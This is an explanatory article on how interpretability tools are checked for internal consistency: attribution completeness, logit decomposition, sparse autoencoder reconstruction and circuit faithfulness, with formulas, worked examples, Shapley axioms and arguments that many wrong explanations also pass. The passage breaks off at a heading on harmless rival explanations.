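# What internal consistency checks show about interpretability tools

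## The four checks and what they compare

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Engineers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of internal numbers that determine its outputs, and nobody writes down what those numbers mean. Researchers have built tools that produce explanations after the fact, such as how much each pixel contributed to a label or which parts of a language model pushed it towards a particular next word.

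Explanations from interpretability tools are hard to verify because researchers usually have no independent knowledge of how the model works. When an explanation looks odd, the tool may be wrong, or the model may really be doing something odd. So researchers rely on internal checks, which need only the tool's output and the model. Four are common. The first tests whether the contributions of the input features add up to the model's output. The second tests whether the contributions of a language model's parts add up to its score for a word. The third tests whether a small network called a sparse autoencoder can rebuild the model's internal state. The fourth tests whether a small subset of the model's parts, called a circuit, reproduces most of its behaviour.

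People disagree about what passing these checks shows. Some count it as real evidence that the explanation is correct. Others reply that many wrong explanations pass too, and some would rather judge a tool by what it lets people do instead. To follow the dispute, readers need to know what each check compares.

### Activations, logits and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of steps, each of which computes one list of numbers from another. The numbers between the input and the output are called activations. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which are fixed once training ends. The last list holds the logits, which are the model's raw scores for each class in an image classifier, or for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model. A standard formula then converts the logits to probabilities. In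 the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the last internal list has 1,600 numbers, which the model multiplies by a matrix to get 50,257 logits, as the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist explains in *interpreting GPT* (2020).

Most current language models are transformers, which keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. The model's parts add to this vector one after another. Attention heads bring in information from other tokens' positions, and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers transform what is already at a position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as "simply the sum" of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A later part can cancel an earlier part's output only by adding its negative.

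Researchers test whether a part of a model matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with something uninformative and seeing how the output changes. The replacement may be zero, the part's average over many inputs, or its value on another input, and the choice affects the result. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) use values from another input in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, because they argue that the part then only takes values it would take when the model runs normally.

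A baseline is the input that an attribution method compares the actual input against. If a pixel "contributed 0.3" to a score, that figure is relative to a baseline where the pixel was absent or neutral. For images, *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests a black image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other options in use, including the average input, a blurred copy of the image and random samples from the training data.

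### The four formulas

An attribution is a number for each input feature or model part that stands for its share in an output. Attributions have the property of completeness when they sum to the output minus the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Here $f$ is the model's score, $x$ the input, $x'$ the baseline and $a_i$ the attribution of feature $i$. Sarpong and Commey apply integrated gradients to a toy model that multiplies two inputs, $f = x_1 x_2$, at the input (1, 1). This method, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, follows a straight line from the baseline to the input and adds up how steeply the score responds to each feature along the way. From the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 0.5, and 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 − 0. From the baseline (1, 0), the first feature already has its final value, so it gets 0 and the second gets 1, which also add up to 1 − 0. When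 the baseline is a distribution of inputs, the model's average output over that distribution replaces $f(x')$.

The property has different names in other methods. It is called efficiency for Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added. It is called conservation in layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time and keeps the total constant.

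The second check applies the same idea to the parts of a transformer. The model computes a token's logit by multiplying the final residual stream with a fixed vector for that token, and since the residual stream is a sum, the logit is a sum too:

$$\text{logit}(y) = \sum_j w_y \cdot c_j$$

where $c_j$ is what part $j$ added to the stream and $w_y$ is the vector for token $y$. Researchers call this split direct logit attribution. Suppose the starting vector contributes 0.5, one attention head 2.0, another head −0.8 and an MLP layer 1.3. The logit is then 3.0. A related tool, the logit lens, applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at a middle layer. It gives something like a running total, where direct logit attribution gives the individual entries.

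Real models complicate the sum because they rescale the residual stream just before the final step, by a factor that depends on the whole stream. The usual remedy, used for instance in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), is to hold the factor at the value it had when the model ran. Each part's effect on the logits is then linear, and the effects, plus any constant terms, still add up to the model's logits because this is the factor the model used.

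A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rebuilds a model's activations from a few active entries out of a large dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has a direction and a rule for when it is active. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, gave their SAEs 64 latents for every dimension of the activation. The check compares the original activation $h$ with the reconstruction $\hat h$. The plain reconstruction error is the squared distance $\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2$, and explained variance puts that error on a common scale by dividing it by the variation there was to capture:

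$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

with $\bar h$ the average activation and both sums running over many inputs. For a one-number activation that takes the values 0, 2, 4 and 6 on four inputs, and an SAE that returns 1, 2, 4 and 5, the squared errors sum to 2 and the squared distances from the average (which is 3) sum to 20. The explained variance is 0.9.

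A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that someone proposes as the mechanism of one behaviour. To test it, researchers ablate everything outside the circuit and see how much of the behaviour survives. The score $m$ is usually a difference between two logits, for example how strongly the model prefers "Mary" to "John" as the recipient when John is the one giving. Faithfulness is then

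$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{all ablated})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{all ablated})}$$

If the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, faithfulness is 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. At 0 the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and at 1 it matches the full model's average score. (Circuit researchers also use the word "completeness", for a different test: they ablate the circuit itself and look for a value near 0. So in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) a perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.)

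### Identities, fits and measurements

Each of the four checks makes a comparison that should come out near some target, but the checks can miss their targets for very different reasons.

Completeness and the logit split hold by construction. The transformer adds its parts' outputs together, so a correct list of those outputs must sum to the logit. For integrated gradients, completeness follows from a theorem of calculus. KernelSHAP, a popular method that estimates Shapley values by regression, imposes the sum as a hard constraint on the fit, as Sarpong and Commey describe, so its attributions add up however poor the estimates are. An equation of this sort is an accounting identity, which holds because of how its quantities are defined, whatever the explanation is.

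An identity can still fail when a computer calculates it, and the failure reveals an error. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the path from baseline to input with a finite number of steps. They found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5%, and they advise developers to check the sum and add steps if it is off. A trial balance in bookkeeping works in much the same way. The bookkeeper lists every account and confirms that total debits equal total credits. A mistyped figure on one side breaks the balance, but a rent payment entered under repairs does not, because debits still equal credits.

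Reconstruction differs because no definition guarantees it. An SAE reconstructs well only to the extent that training has succeeded. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard training objective as the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on how active the latents are. Since one of these two terms directly rewards high explained variance, it would be odd to treat a high score as surprising confirmation of the dictionary. The check can still fail to some degree, and Marks and colleagues report that their SAEs missed between 1% and 15% of the variance.

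Researchers measure faithfulness by switching off most of the model and running what remains, and the formula doesn't limit the score to between 0 and 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) tests circuits on sentences that are ambiguous until a late word settles them, and reports a faithfulness of 0.07 for one circuit and 3.48 for another. The first circuit recovers almost none of the full model's preference. The second prefers its answer far more strongly than the full model does, presumably because the ablation removed parts that were weakening the preference.

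Fitting and measuring partly overlap. Some circuit-finding methods use gradient descent to learn which parts they can drop without changing the behaviour, so high faithfulness on the training examples is partly a result of fitting. SAE researchers also often add an experiment in which they put the reconstruction back into the running model and measure how much worse it predicts text. If the model's loss (its prediction error) is 3.0 normally, 8.0 with the activation ablated and 3.5 with the reconstruction, the recovered share is (8.0 − 3.5) / (8.0 − 3.0) = 0.9, a fraction with the same form as faithfulness.

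| Check | Formula | Can it fail? | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x')$ | Only through a bug or a rough approximation | The computation is wrong or needs more steps |
| Logit split | $\text{logit}(y) = \sum_j w_y \cdot c_j$ | Only through a bug, a missing term or a mishandled rescaling | A part is absent from the list, or the sum is wrong |
| SAE reconstruction | $1 - \sum \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 / \sum \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2$ near 1 | Yes, though training pushes against it | The dictionary misses part of what varies in the activations |
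| Circuit faithfulness | $\frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{all ablated})}{m(\text{model}) - m(\text{all ablated})}$ near 1 | Yes, in both directions | The circuit lacks parts that matter, including parts that restrain the behaviour |

### The balancing item

There is a simple way to turn a check that can fail into one that can't. Marks and colleagues write each activation as the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term:

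$$h = \hat h + \epsilon$$

The two sides always agree because $\epsilon$ is defined as the activation minus the SAE's output. In the one-number example above, the SAE returned 5 for an activation of 6, so the error term is 1. If an SAE with a random dictionary returned 0.2 instead, the error term would be 5.8 and the equation would still hold.

Balancing items can be useful. Marks and colleagues keep theirs so that they can trace a behaviour through latents and errors together, without claiming that the latents cover everything. In their tests, removing the error terms for the residual stream severely disrupted the model. A recent method, *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), splits each layer's contribution to a difference between two logits into contributions from individual features, and assigns the remainder to a "readout residual". Attribution graphs, which trace how latents influence one another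 on a single prompt, contain error terms for the same reason. Once an equation includes a balancing item, the sum closes however good or bad the explanation is, so the explanation has to be judged by how large the leftover is and how much of the behaviour depends on it.

Even when the leftover is small, there can be large terms that cancel each other. In one example from *Sparse Readout Prism*, the final layer contributes a net +0.7 logits. Features related to verifying and checking contribute +3.5 at that layer, and other features, including some for "assume" and similar verbs, offset most of it.

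### Five claims

Someone who reports that a tool passed its check might mean any of five things. The earlier logit of 3.0 can illustrate each.

1. The arithmetic is right. The listed contributions, 0.5, 2.0, −0.8 and 1.3, do sum to 3.0.
2. Nothing is left out. No other part of the model wrote anything that bears on this logit.
3. The explanation is the only one that fits. Researchers call an explanation identifiable when the evidence they allow fits that one and no other. A different way of dividing up the 3.0, equally consistent with the model, would defeat this claim.
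4. It predicts interventions. Removing the head that scored 2.0 lowers the logit by 2.0.
5. It holds on other inputs. The same head does the same job in other sentences.

The first claim can be true while the fourth is very inaccurate, and the rescaling step in transformers is enough to cause this. Removing a head's output from the final residual stream also changes the scaling factor. Direct logit attribution ignores that change. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares the attribution with the measured effect of removal across all the attention heads of a model. The attribution missed the measured effect by about 49% on average (confidence interval 30% to 66%). In versions of the model without the rescaling, the two matched.

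Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for evaluating interpretability methods, which only partly overlap with the five claims. Completeness (how much of the behaviour the explanation accounts for) is close to the second claim. Attribution faithfulness and causal validity both concern interventions. Stability, which covers changes of random seed and rewordings of the input, bears on the third and fifth claims. None of the four checks measures the last dimension, human interpretability, which Barez and colleagues would assess by testing whether people who have the explanation predict the model's behaviour better or fix more of its errors.

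## The case for trusting a tool that passes

Sundararajan and colleagues wrote down internal properties that a good attribution method should have, then looked for a method that has them, because they could not find an external test they trusted. One common test alters the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest and measures how far the model's score drops. But the altered image may look like nothing in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. Another test measures how much of the attribution falls inside a box people have drawn around the object. This counts against a method that highlights the leaf under a butterfly, even if the model uses the leaf. None of the tests they could think of separated a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or from strange data.

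An attribution method satisfies completeness if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at a baseline. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" calls this a sanity check that the method is "somewhat comprehensive in its accounting", and describes it as clearly desirable when people use the score as a number, as when a model estimates insurance premiums from credit data. Suppose the model puts someone's premium $300 above the baseline. If the attributions add up to only $180, they leave the other $120 unexplained.

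Completeness also gives the individual numbers a unit. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) says that it "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". An attribution of 0.4 then stands for 0.4 of the change in the output. Completeness also gives the contributions a common total, without which percentages would mean little. Sundararajan and colleagues use such percentages for a model that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. For one molecule, they report that bonded pairs of atoms contribute 46% of the score and all other pairs −3%.

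### Why integrated gradients add up

The simplest attribution method uses only the gradient, which is how steeply the output responds to each feature at the actual input. Sundararajan and colleagues show how this can fail, using the one-variable function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output changes by 1, and only $x$ can be responsible. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so the method gives $x$ no credit.

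Integrated gradients avoid this by collecting the gradient along the whole line from baseline to input:

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, as it should be.

The proof that this always works is short. Write $\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$ for the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate

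$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f(\gamma(\alpha)) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(\alpha))$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $f(x) - f(x')$ on the left and $\sum_i a_i$ on the right. This is the gradient theorem. Sundararajan and colleagues state it for functions that are differentiable almost everywhere, a weak condition that the usual networks meet.

A small example shows how the check exposes an approximation with too few steps. Take $f(x) = x^2$ with baseline 0 and input 1. The gradient is $2x$ and the true total is 1. If a program divides the line into $m$ steps and takes the gradient at the right end of each, it gets

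$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{2k}{m} = 1 + \frac{1}{m}$$

Ten steps give 1.1 and a hundred give 1.01. Anyone can see that ten steps are too few by comparing 1.1 with $f(1) - f(0)$, without solving the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for a highly nonlinear translation model.

However, the comparison detects only the net error. For $f = x_1^2 - x_2^2$ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the same ten steps give attributions of 1.1 and −1.1. Each is off by 10%, but they add up to the correct total of 0.

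### One answer from four axioms

If two features together change an output by 5, completeness allows attributions of 2 and 3, but also 5 and 0, or 100 and −95. Defenders of the check accept this, but argue that only one set of attributions satisfies both completeness and a few other reasonable requirements.

The best-known result of this kind comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 studied how to divide a payoff among the players of a cooperative game. In attribution the players are features. Let $v(S)$ be the change in output when only the features in the set $S$ are present, so that $v$ is 0 for the empty set. Shapley's four axioms are:

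- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N)$, where $N$ is the set of all features.
- Symmetry: two features get equal shares if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a feature that never adds anything gets 0.
- Additivity: if $v$ is the sum of two games, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in those games.

Only one rule satisfies all four:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

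Here $d$ is the number of features. The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the set $S$, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order.

Sarpong and Commey sketch why no other rule is possible. Consider a game that pays 1 if every member of some group $T$ is present, and 0 otherwise. Features outside $T$ are null players and get 0. Symmetry gives the members equal shares, and efficiency fixes each share at $1/|T|$. Any $v$ is a weighted sum of such games in exactly one way, so additivity determines the shares for every $v$. For example, suppose feature 1 alone is worth 1, feature 2 alone is worth 2, and both together are worth 5. The extra 2 comes from having both features, so each gets half of it, and the shares are 2 and 3.

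Efficiency supplies the amounts in this proof. Without it, someone could double every share and still satisfy the other three axioms.

Integrated gradients have similar theoretical support. The proof above works for any smooth path between baseline and input, and Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem that only such path methods satisfy completeness along with three other axioms: a null-player rule, linearity, and identical attributions for networks that compute the same function. Requiring symmetry then selects the straight line. They add that the Shapley rule also qualifies if averaging over several paths is allowed, and the two methods can disagree. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients attribute the whole change to $x_1$, while the Shapley rule splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat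 subjective", which is a fairly large concession in an argument for uniqueness.

Still, the axioms constrain attributions a lot. In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove that if a model depends on only one feature, completeness and the null-player rule together give that feature the entire change and the others 0. Adding linearity fixes every attribution for any model that is a sum of one-feature functions, so methods that satisfy these axioms and share a baseline can differ only in how they divide interactions. However, Taimeskhanov and Garreau think the axioms are too restrictive, because they push every method towards multiplying gradients by inputs, which may bring in the known faults of that approach.

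### From one layer to the whole network

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, keeps its total constant by bookkeeping at each layer. The relevance of the output neuron is the output score. From there, the method divides the relevance $R_k$ of each neuron $k$ completely among the neurons that feed it. Write $R_{i \leftarrow k}$ for the part that goes to neuron $i$. The relevance of $i$ is the sum of all the parts it receives, so

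$$\sum_k R_k = \sum_k \sum_i R_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_i \sum_k R_{i \leftarrow k} = \sum_i R_i$$

The total relevance is therefore the same one layer down. Repeating this step back to the input gives pixel relevances that add up to $f(x)$, which is completeness for a baseline whose output is zero.

The basic rule divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. If a neuron with relevance 6 received 2 from one input and 1 from another, those inputs get 4 and 2. Biases, the constants that a network adds at each neuron, take a share of the relevance. If the neuron also received 1 from its bias, the two inputs together get only 4.5 of the 6. Bach and colleagues give a formula for this loss, which can explain a shortfall in the total.

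They also acknowledge that conservation alone neither determines a single decomposition nor guarantees a meaningful one. Their counterexample divides a linear classifier's score among the features in proportion to the absolute size of each one's contribution. The shares add up to the score, but every feature gets the same sign as the prediction, including those that counted against it.

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, applies the same idea to differences from a baseline. For every neuron, the contributions of its inputs must add up to the neuron's own change, $\Delta y$. Dividing a contribution by the change in the input that made it gives a multiplier $m$, which resembles a gradient over a finite step. Multipliers combine across layers by a chain rule:

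$$m_{x_i z} = \sum_j m_{x_i y_j}\, m_{y_j z}$$

Multiply by $\Delta x_i$ and sum over the inputs. Since the contributions to each middle neuron already add up to $\Delta y_j$, the result is

$$\sum_i m_{x_i z}\,\Delta x_i = \sum_j m_{y_j z}\,\Delta y_j = \Delta z$$

The local sums thus guarantee the global one. Biases no longer leak, because they are the same at the baseline and cancel.

### What a failed check reveals

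As with the bookkeeper's trial balance, a mismatch proves that something is wrong, but a match rules out only the faults that would have changed the total. Suppose a logit of 3.0 is the sum of contributions of 0.5, 2.0, −0.8 and 1.3. Leaving out the head that contributed −0.8 gives 3.8, and counting the head that contributed 2.0 twice gives 5.0. In both cases the gap is the same size as the mishandled entry, so it can suggest which entry to check.

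Researchers have found real faults with consistency checks. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) checked whether a method that multiplies gradients by inputs conserves relevance, meaning that the total stays the same as it passes through each component of a transformer. Conservation failed in the attention heads, and failed badly in LayerNorm, the step that rescales the residual stream. Doubling the vector that enters LayerNorm leaves the output almost unchanged, so the gradient along that vector is close to zero and nearly all the relevance disappears. Ali and colleagues repaired both steps by treating the attention weights and the scaling factor as constants. Relevance was then conserved, and the new method beat existing ones on most of their tasks, in tests that add or remove input features and track the model's output.

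Those removal tests are needed to justify the repair. Attention weights depend on the input, but the repaired method gives no credit to a token that matters only because it changes those weights. The balanced total can't show whether the repair's benefits outweigh this loss.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier relevance-propagation methods for transformers missed a path, because they had no entry for position. Transformers need information about each token's position in the text, and some models supply it by adding a position vector to each token's starting vector. Bakish and colleagues prove that leaving position out breaks conservation in such models. Their version, which gives position its own entries, did significantly better in tests on text and images. Ali and colleagues had confirmed that their own total balanced, but they had counted the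 token and position vectors together as the input, so their total had nothing missing. Whether a check exposes a missing path can therefore depend on what its users count as the input.

A method can also fail the check even when all its numbers are correct. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output rises from 0 to 1 when either of two inputs is on. When both are on, removing one changes nothing, so a method that removes one input at a time gives each a score of 0. These scores correctly describe the effect of removing each input alone, but they can't be presented as shares of the output, because they add up to 0 while the output is 1.

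### What gives a check power

A pass should raise confidence in a tool more when wrong tools rarely pass. Suppose half of all tools are right, and right tools always pass. If only one in five wrong tools passes, a pass raises the chance that a tool is right from 50% to 83%. If all wrong tools pass, the chance stays at 50%.

The check can catch a faulty tool only if the two sides of the comparison are computed separately. Integrated gradients meet this condition because one side comes from gradients at many points along a line and the other from two ordinary runs of the model, so a bug in the gradient code will usually show up as a gap. KernelSHAP doesn't meet it, because it forces its attributions to add up to the required total. Neither does any method that rescales its results at the end. If the output changes by 1 and the attributions are 0.2 and 0.3, rescaling turns them into 0.4 and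 0.6, which hides a gap that might have led someone to a missing path.

Checking parts of the network separately also helps, because errors in different places can cancel out in a single total for the whole network. Ali and colleagues could trace the fault to two kinds of component because they had an equation for each. Developers can also measure a check's power by planting faults in a working tool and counting how many the check catches, as Kakati and Puhan (2026) did in *MambaLIFT*.

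By this standard, SAE reconstruction and circuit faithfulness have an initial advantage, because both compare the explanation with something the model computed on its own, so a bad explanation has a real chance of failing to match it. The limit on active latents should also make it hard for an SAE to score well by accident.

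## The case that many wrong explanations also pass

Completeness is a single equation, but an attribution method has to produce a number for every feature. With $n$ features, someone can pick $n-1$ of the attributions freely and set the last one to whatever value gives the required total. For a greyscale image of 200 by 200 pixels, 39,999 of the 40,000 attributions could be random numbers and the explanation would still satisfy completeness.

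Many wrong explanations can also pass the other checks. A logit of the smallest GPT-2 model is a sum of at least 157 terms (144 attention heads, 12 MLP layers and the starting vector), and the check tests only the total. SAEs with 64 latents per dimension, like those Marks and colleagues trained, have 64 unknown values for every number they must reproduce. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 connections between the parts of the same GPT-2 model, which allow $2^{32491}$ possible circuits, each with a single faithfulness score.

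Nobody fills in attributions at random, so counting the wrong explanations that could pass a check doesn't by itself show that wrong explanations pass in practice. But for each check, it is easy to build a useless explanation that always passes.

### Four useless explanations

Take the change in the model's output and divide it equally among the features:

$$a_i = \frac{f(x) - f(x')}{n}$$

This is complete for every model, and anyone can compute it without looking inside the model at all. One might expect Shapley's symmetry axiom to exclude it. But the equal split treats all features alike, so it satisfies symmetry, and it satisfies efficiency and additivity as well. As Gonçalves-Dosantos, Martínez and Sánchez-Soriano (2026), in *Null player neutrality in TU-games*, explain, it violates only the null-player axiom, which gives 0 to a feature that never adds anything. They also show that any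 mixture of the equal split and the Shapley rule satisfies the other three axioms. In the earlier example with Shapley shares of 2 and 3, the equal shares are 2.5 and 2.5, and a half-and-half mixture gives 2.25 and 2.75. (Gonçalves-Dosantos and colleagues see ethical reasons to pay people who contribute nothing. It's hard to think of a similar reason for crediting a pixel that the model ignores.)

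The null-player axiom rules out less than it seems to, because nearly every pixel in a trained image classifier probably changes the score a little in some combination with others. Someone could also give null features 0 and divide the total equally among the rest. This method satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-player axiom, so only additivity excludes it. Additivity constrains how attributions for different models relate to one another, so it is less obvious why an explanation of one model should have to satisfy it.

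Even together, the usual axioms may leave a choice among paths from baseline to input, and any weighted average of paths also gives complete attributions, as *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) notes. For $f = x_1 x_2$ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), raising $x_1$ first attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$, and raising $x_2$ first reverses them. Weighted averages of the two paths give every split in between. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* reports counterexamples to the original claim that integrated gradients are the only path method that preserves symmetry. It restores uniqueness by adding axioms, such as one requiring that attributions not depend on a feature's units. Sarpong and Commey conclude that asking which of two attributions is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

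For reconstruction, give an autoencoder two latents for each coordinate of the activation, one for positive values and one for negative values:

$$h_i = \max(0, h_i) - \max(0, -h_i)$$

The activation (3, −2) turns on the "positive first coordinate" latent at 3 and the "negative second coordinate" latent at 2, and the decoder combines them into (3, −2). With $2n$ latents, the autoencoder rebuilds any activation of $n$ numbers exactly. Its explained variance is therefore 1 for every network, but its dictionary only lists the coordinates that researchers already found hard to interpret.

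Sparsity excludes this autoencoder, because about half its latents are active on every input. An SAE that may use only 50 latents at a time can't rebuild 768 arbitrary numbers this way. But sparsity doesn't determine which dictionary is right. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that remixing an autoencoder's latents in any reversible way leaves the reconstruction error unchanged if the decoder undoes the remix. One version may have separate latents for speech and music, while an equally accurate version blends the two. Most blends are less sparse, so a sparsity penalty removes many of them. Several sparse dictionaries can still reach similar scores, and if two concepts always change together in the data, the data can't distinguish them.

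Wrong logit splits can pass even more easily. Suppose we add a vector worth 5 logits to the first head's term in the earlier example and subtract the same vector from the MLP layer's term. The contributions change from 0.5, 2.0, −0.8 and 1.3 to 0.5, 7.0, −0.8 and −3.7, but they still add up to 3.0. Requiring each term to be what the part actually wrote to the residual stream rules this out. This requirement is much stricter than symmetry or sparsity, because it allows only one list of contributions once the parts are defined. The choice of parts still matters, since a part's modest total can hide large terms that cancel.

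The whole model is a perfectly faithful circuit. Nothing lies outside it to ablate, so its faithfulness score is 1. Researchers exclude it by asking for a small circuit, but then they have to choose among small circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found tens of thousands of perfectly scoring explanations of one tiny network. They doubt that simplicity can decide among explanations, and ask whether anyone should dismiss an entirely different one because it needs one more node.

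### Explanations as answers to questions

Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it pictures of people in social situations, and ran the standard analysis of the time, which found brain regions that seemed to predict social emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability tools have the same problem because they can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights.

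The comparison fits only partly. The salmon result was a fluke from testing many spots at once, and better statistical methods remove it. But more data of the same kind won't separate two explanations that fit a network equally well. Méloux and colleagues recognise this and think non-uniqueness is the root cause of the field's false discoveries.

In their framework, an explanation is a surrogate, a simpler stand-in that researchers use to answer questions about the network. Before judging surrogates, researchers have to choose which questions matter ($\mu$), which surrogates they will allow ($\mathcal{E}$) and how to measure a wrong answer ($D$). The score of a surrogate $e$ is its average error:

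$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D\big(q(\text{network}),\, S_e(q)\big)\big]$$

Here $q(\text{network})$ is the true answer to question $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the surrogate's answer. For circuit faithfulness, the allowed surrogates are subsets of the network, the question is what the network will output, and the error is the gap between the circuit's output and the full model's. The explanation is identifiable if only one allowed surrogate has the lowest error, ignoring differences that everyone agrees are trivial, such as the order of an SAE's latents.

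The framework distinguishes four ways to fail:

- Estimation error: researchers have too few examples to measure the errors well.
- Misspecification: none of the allowed explanations answers the questions well.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations answer them equally well.
- Mismatch: the questions that researchers tested aren't the ones their claim is about.

A good score on an internal check is evidence against misspecification, and also against estimation error if researchers measured the score on fresh examples. It is not evidence against the other two failures.

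In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) set 12 selected neurons of a small Qwen model to zero, which reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%. Setting 12 random neurons to zero made almost no difference. Yavuz then replaced the selected neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals, and the answer hardly changed. The model depended on a nearly constant signal from these neurons, which had no visible connection to any particular city. Someone who ran only the first test could easily conclude, wrongly, that the neurons hold information about the city in question.

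Non-identifiability can arise in two ways. In underspecification, the allowed explanations are so flexible that many fit, as with the equal split and the remixed autoencoder. The main remedy is to allow fewer explanations. In overdetermination, the network itself contains several mechanisms that could each produce the behaviour alone. The main remedy then is to ask more questions, because allowing fewer explanations may exclude the right one.

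### Two pathways that both suffice

Méloux and colleagues show this with a model that has one input $X$, which is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes that both copy it. The output is 1 if either node is 1:

$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \lor B$$

The model therefore outputs $X$, and either node alone would be enough to produce it. There are four candidate circuits: neither node, $A$ alone, $B$ alone, and both. To test a circuit, researchers set every node outside it to 0.

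With $B$ at 0, the output is $A$, which equals $X$, so the circuit $\{A\}$ is perfect. By the same reasoning, $\{B\}$ is perfect, and so is $\{A, B\}$, because it is the whole model. Only the empty circuit fails, because it outputs 0 even when $X$ is 1.

Choosing the smallest circuit leaves a tie between $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$. No other selection rule can break the tie if it treats the two nodes alike, because swapping their names does not change the model.

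Now suppose researchers also set single nodes to chosen values and ask each circuit to predict the result. A circuit that leaves out a node predicts that changing that node has no effect. If $X$ is 1 half the time, the circuits are wrong this often:

| Circuit | No intervention | $A$ set to 0 | $A$ set to 1 | $B$ set to 0 | $B$ set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
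| $\{A\}$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $\{B\}$ | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $\{A, B\}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For example, when $X$ is 0 and we set $A$ to 1, the model outputs 1, but the circuit $\{B\}$ predicts 0. Only $\{A, B\}$ predicts the output correctly in every case. Preferring small circuits, which seemed a sensible way to exclude the whole model, would therefore have ruled out the only correct explanation here.

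Adding interventions to the test never enlarges the set of perfect explanations. However, in this example we know which nodes to change. In a large network, a backup pathway may matter only on certain inputs, and Méloux and colleagues say that finding the interventions that would reveal it is an open problem.

Something similar happens in real language models. Yavuz asked three small models two-step questions, such as one leading from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and overwrote them with their values from the first step alone, which usually made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. When the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could often each change it too. This was true for 3 of 10 such questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8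 in Gemma-3-1B. These results show which neurons can change an answer, not necessarily which ones normally produce it. Still, they undermine any claim that the 12 neurons are one indispensable unit, and a wider search might well find more alternatives.

### When rival explanations are harmless

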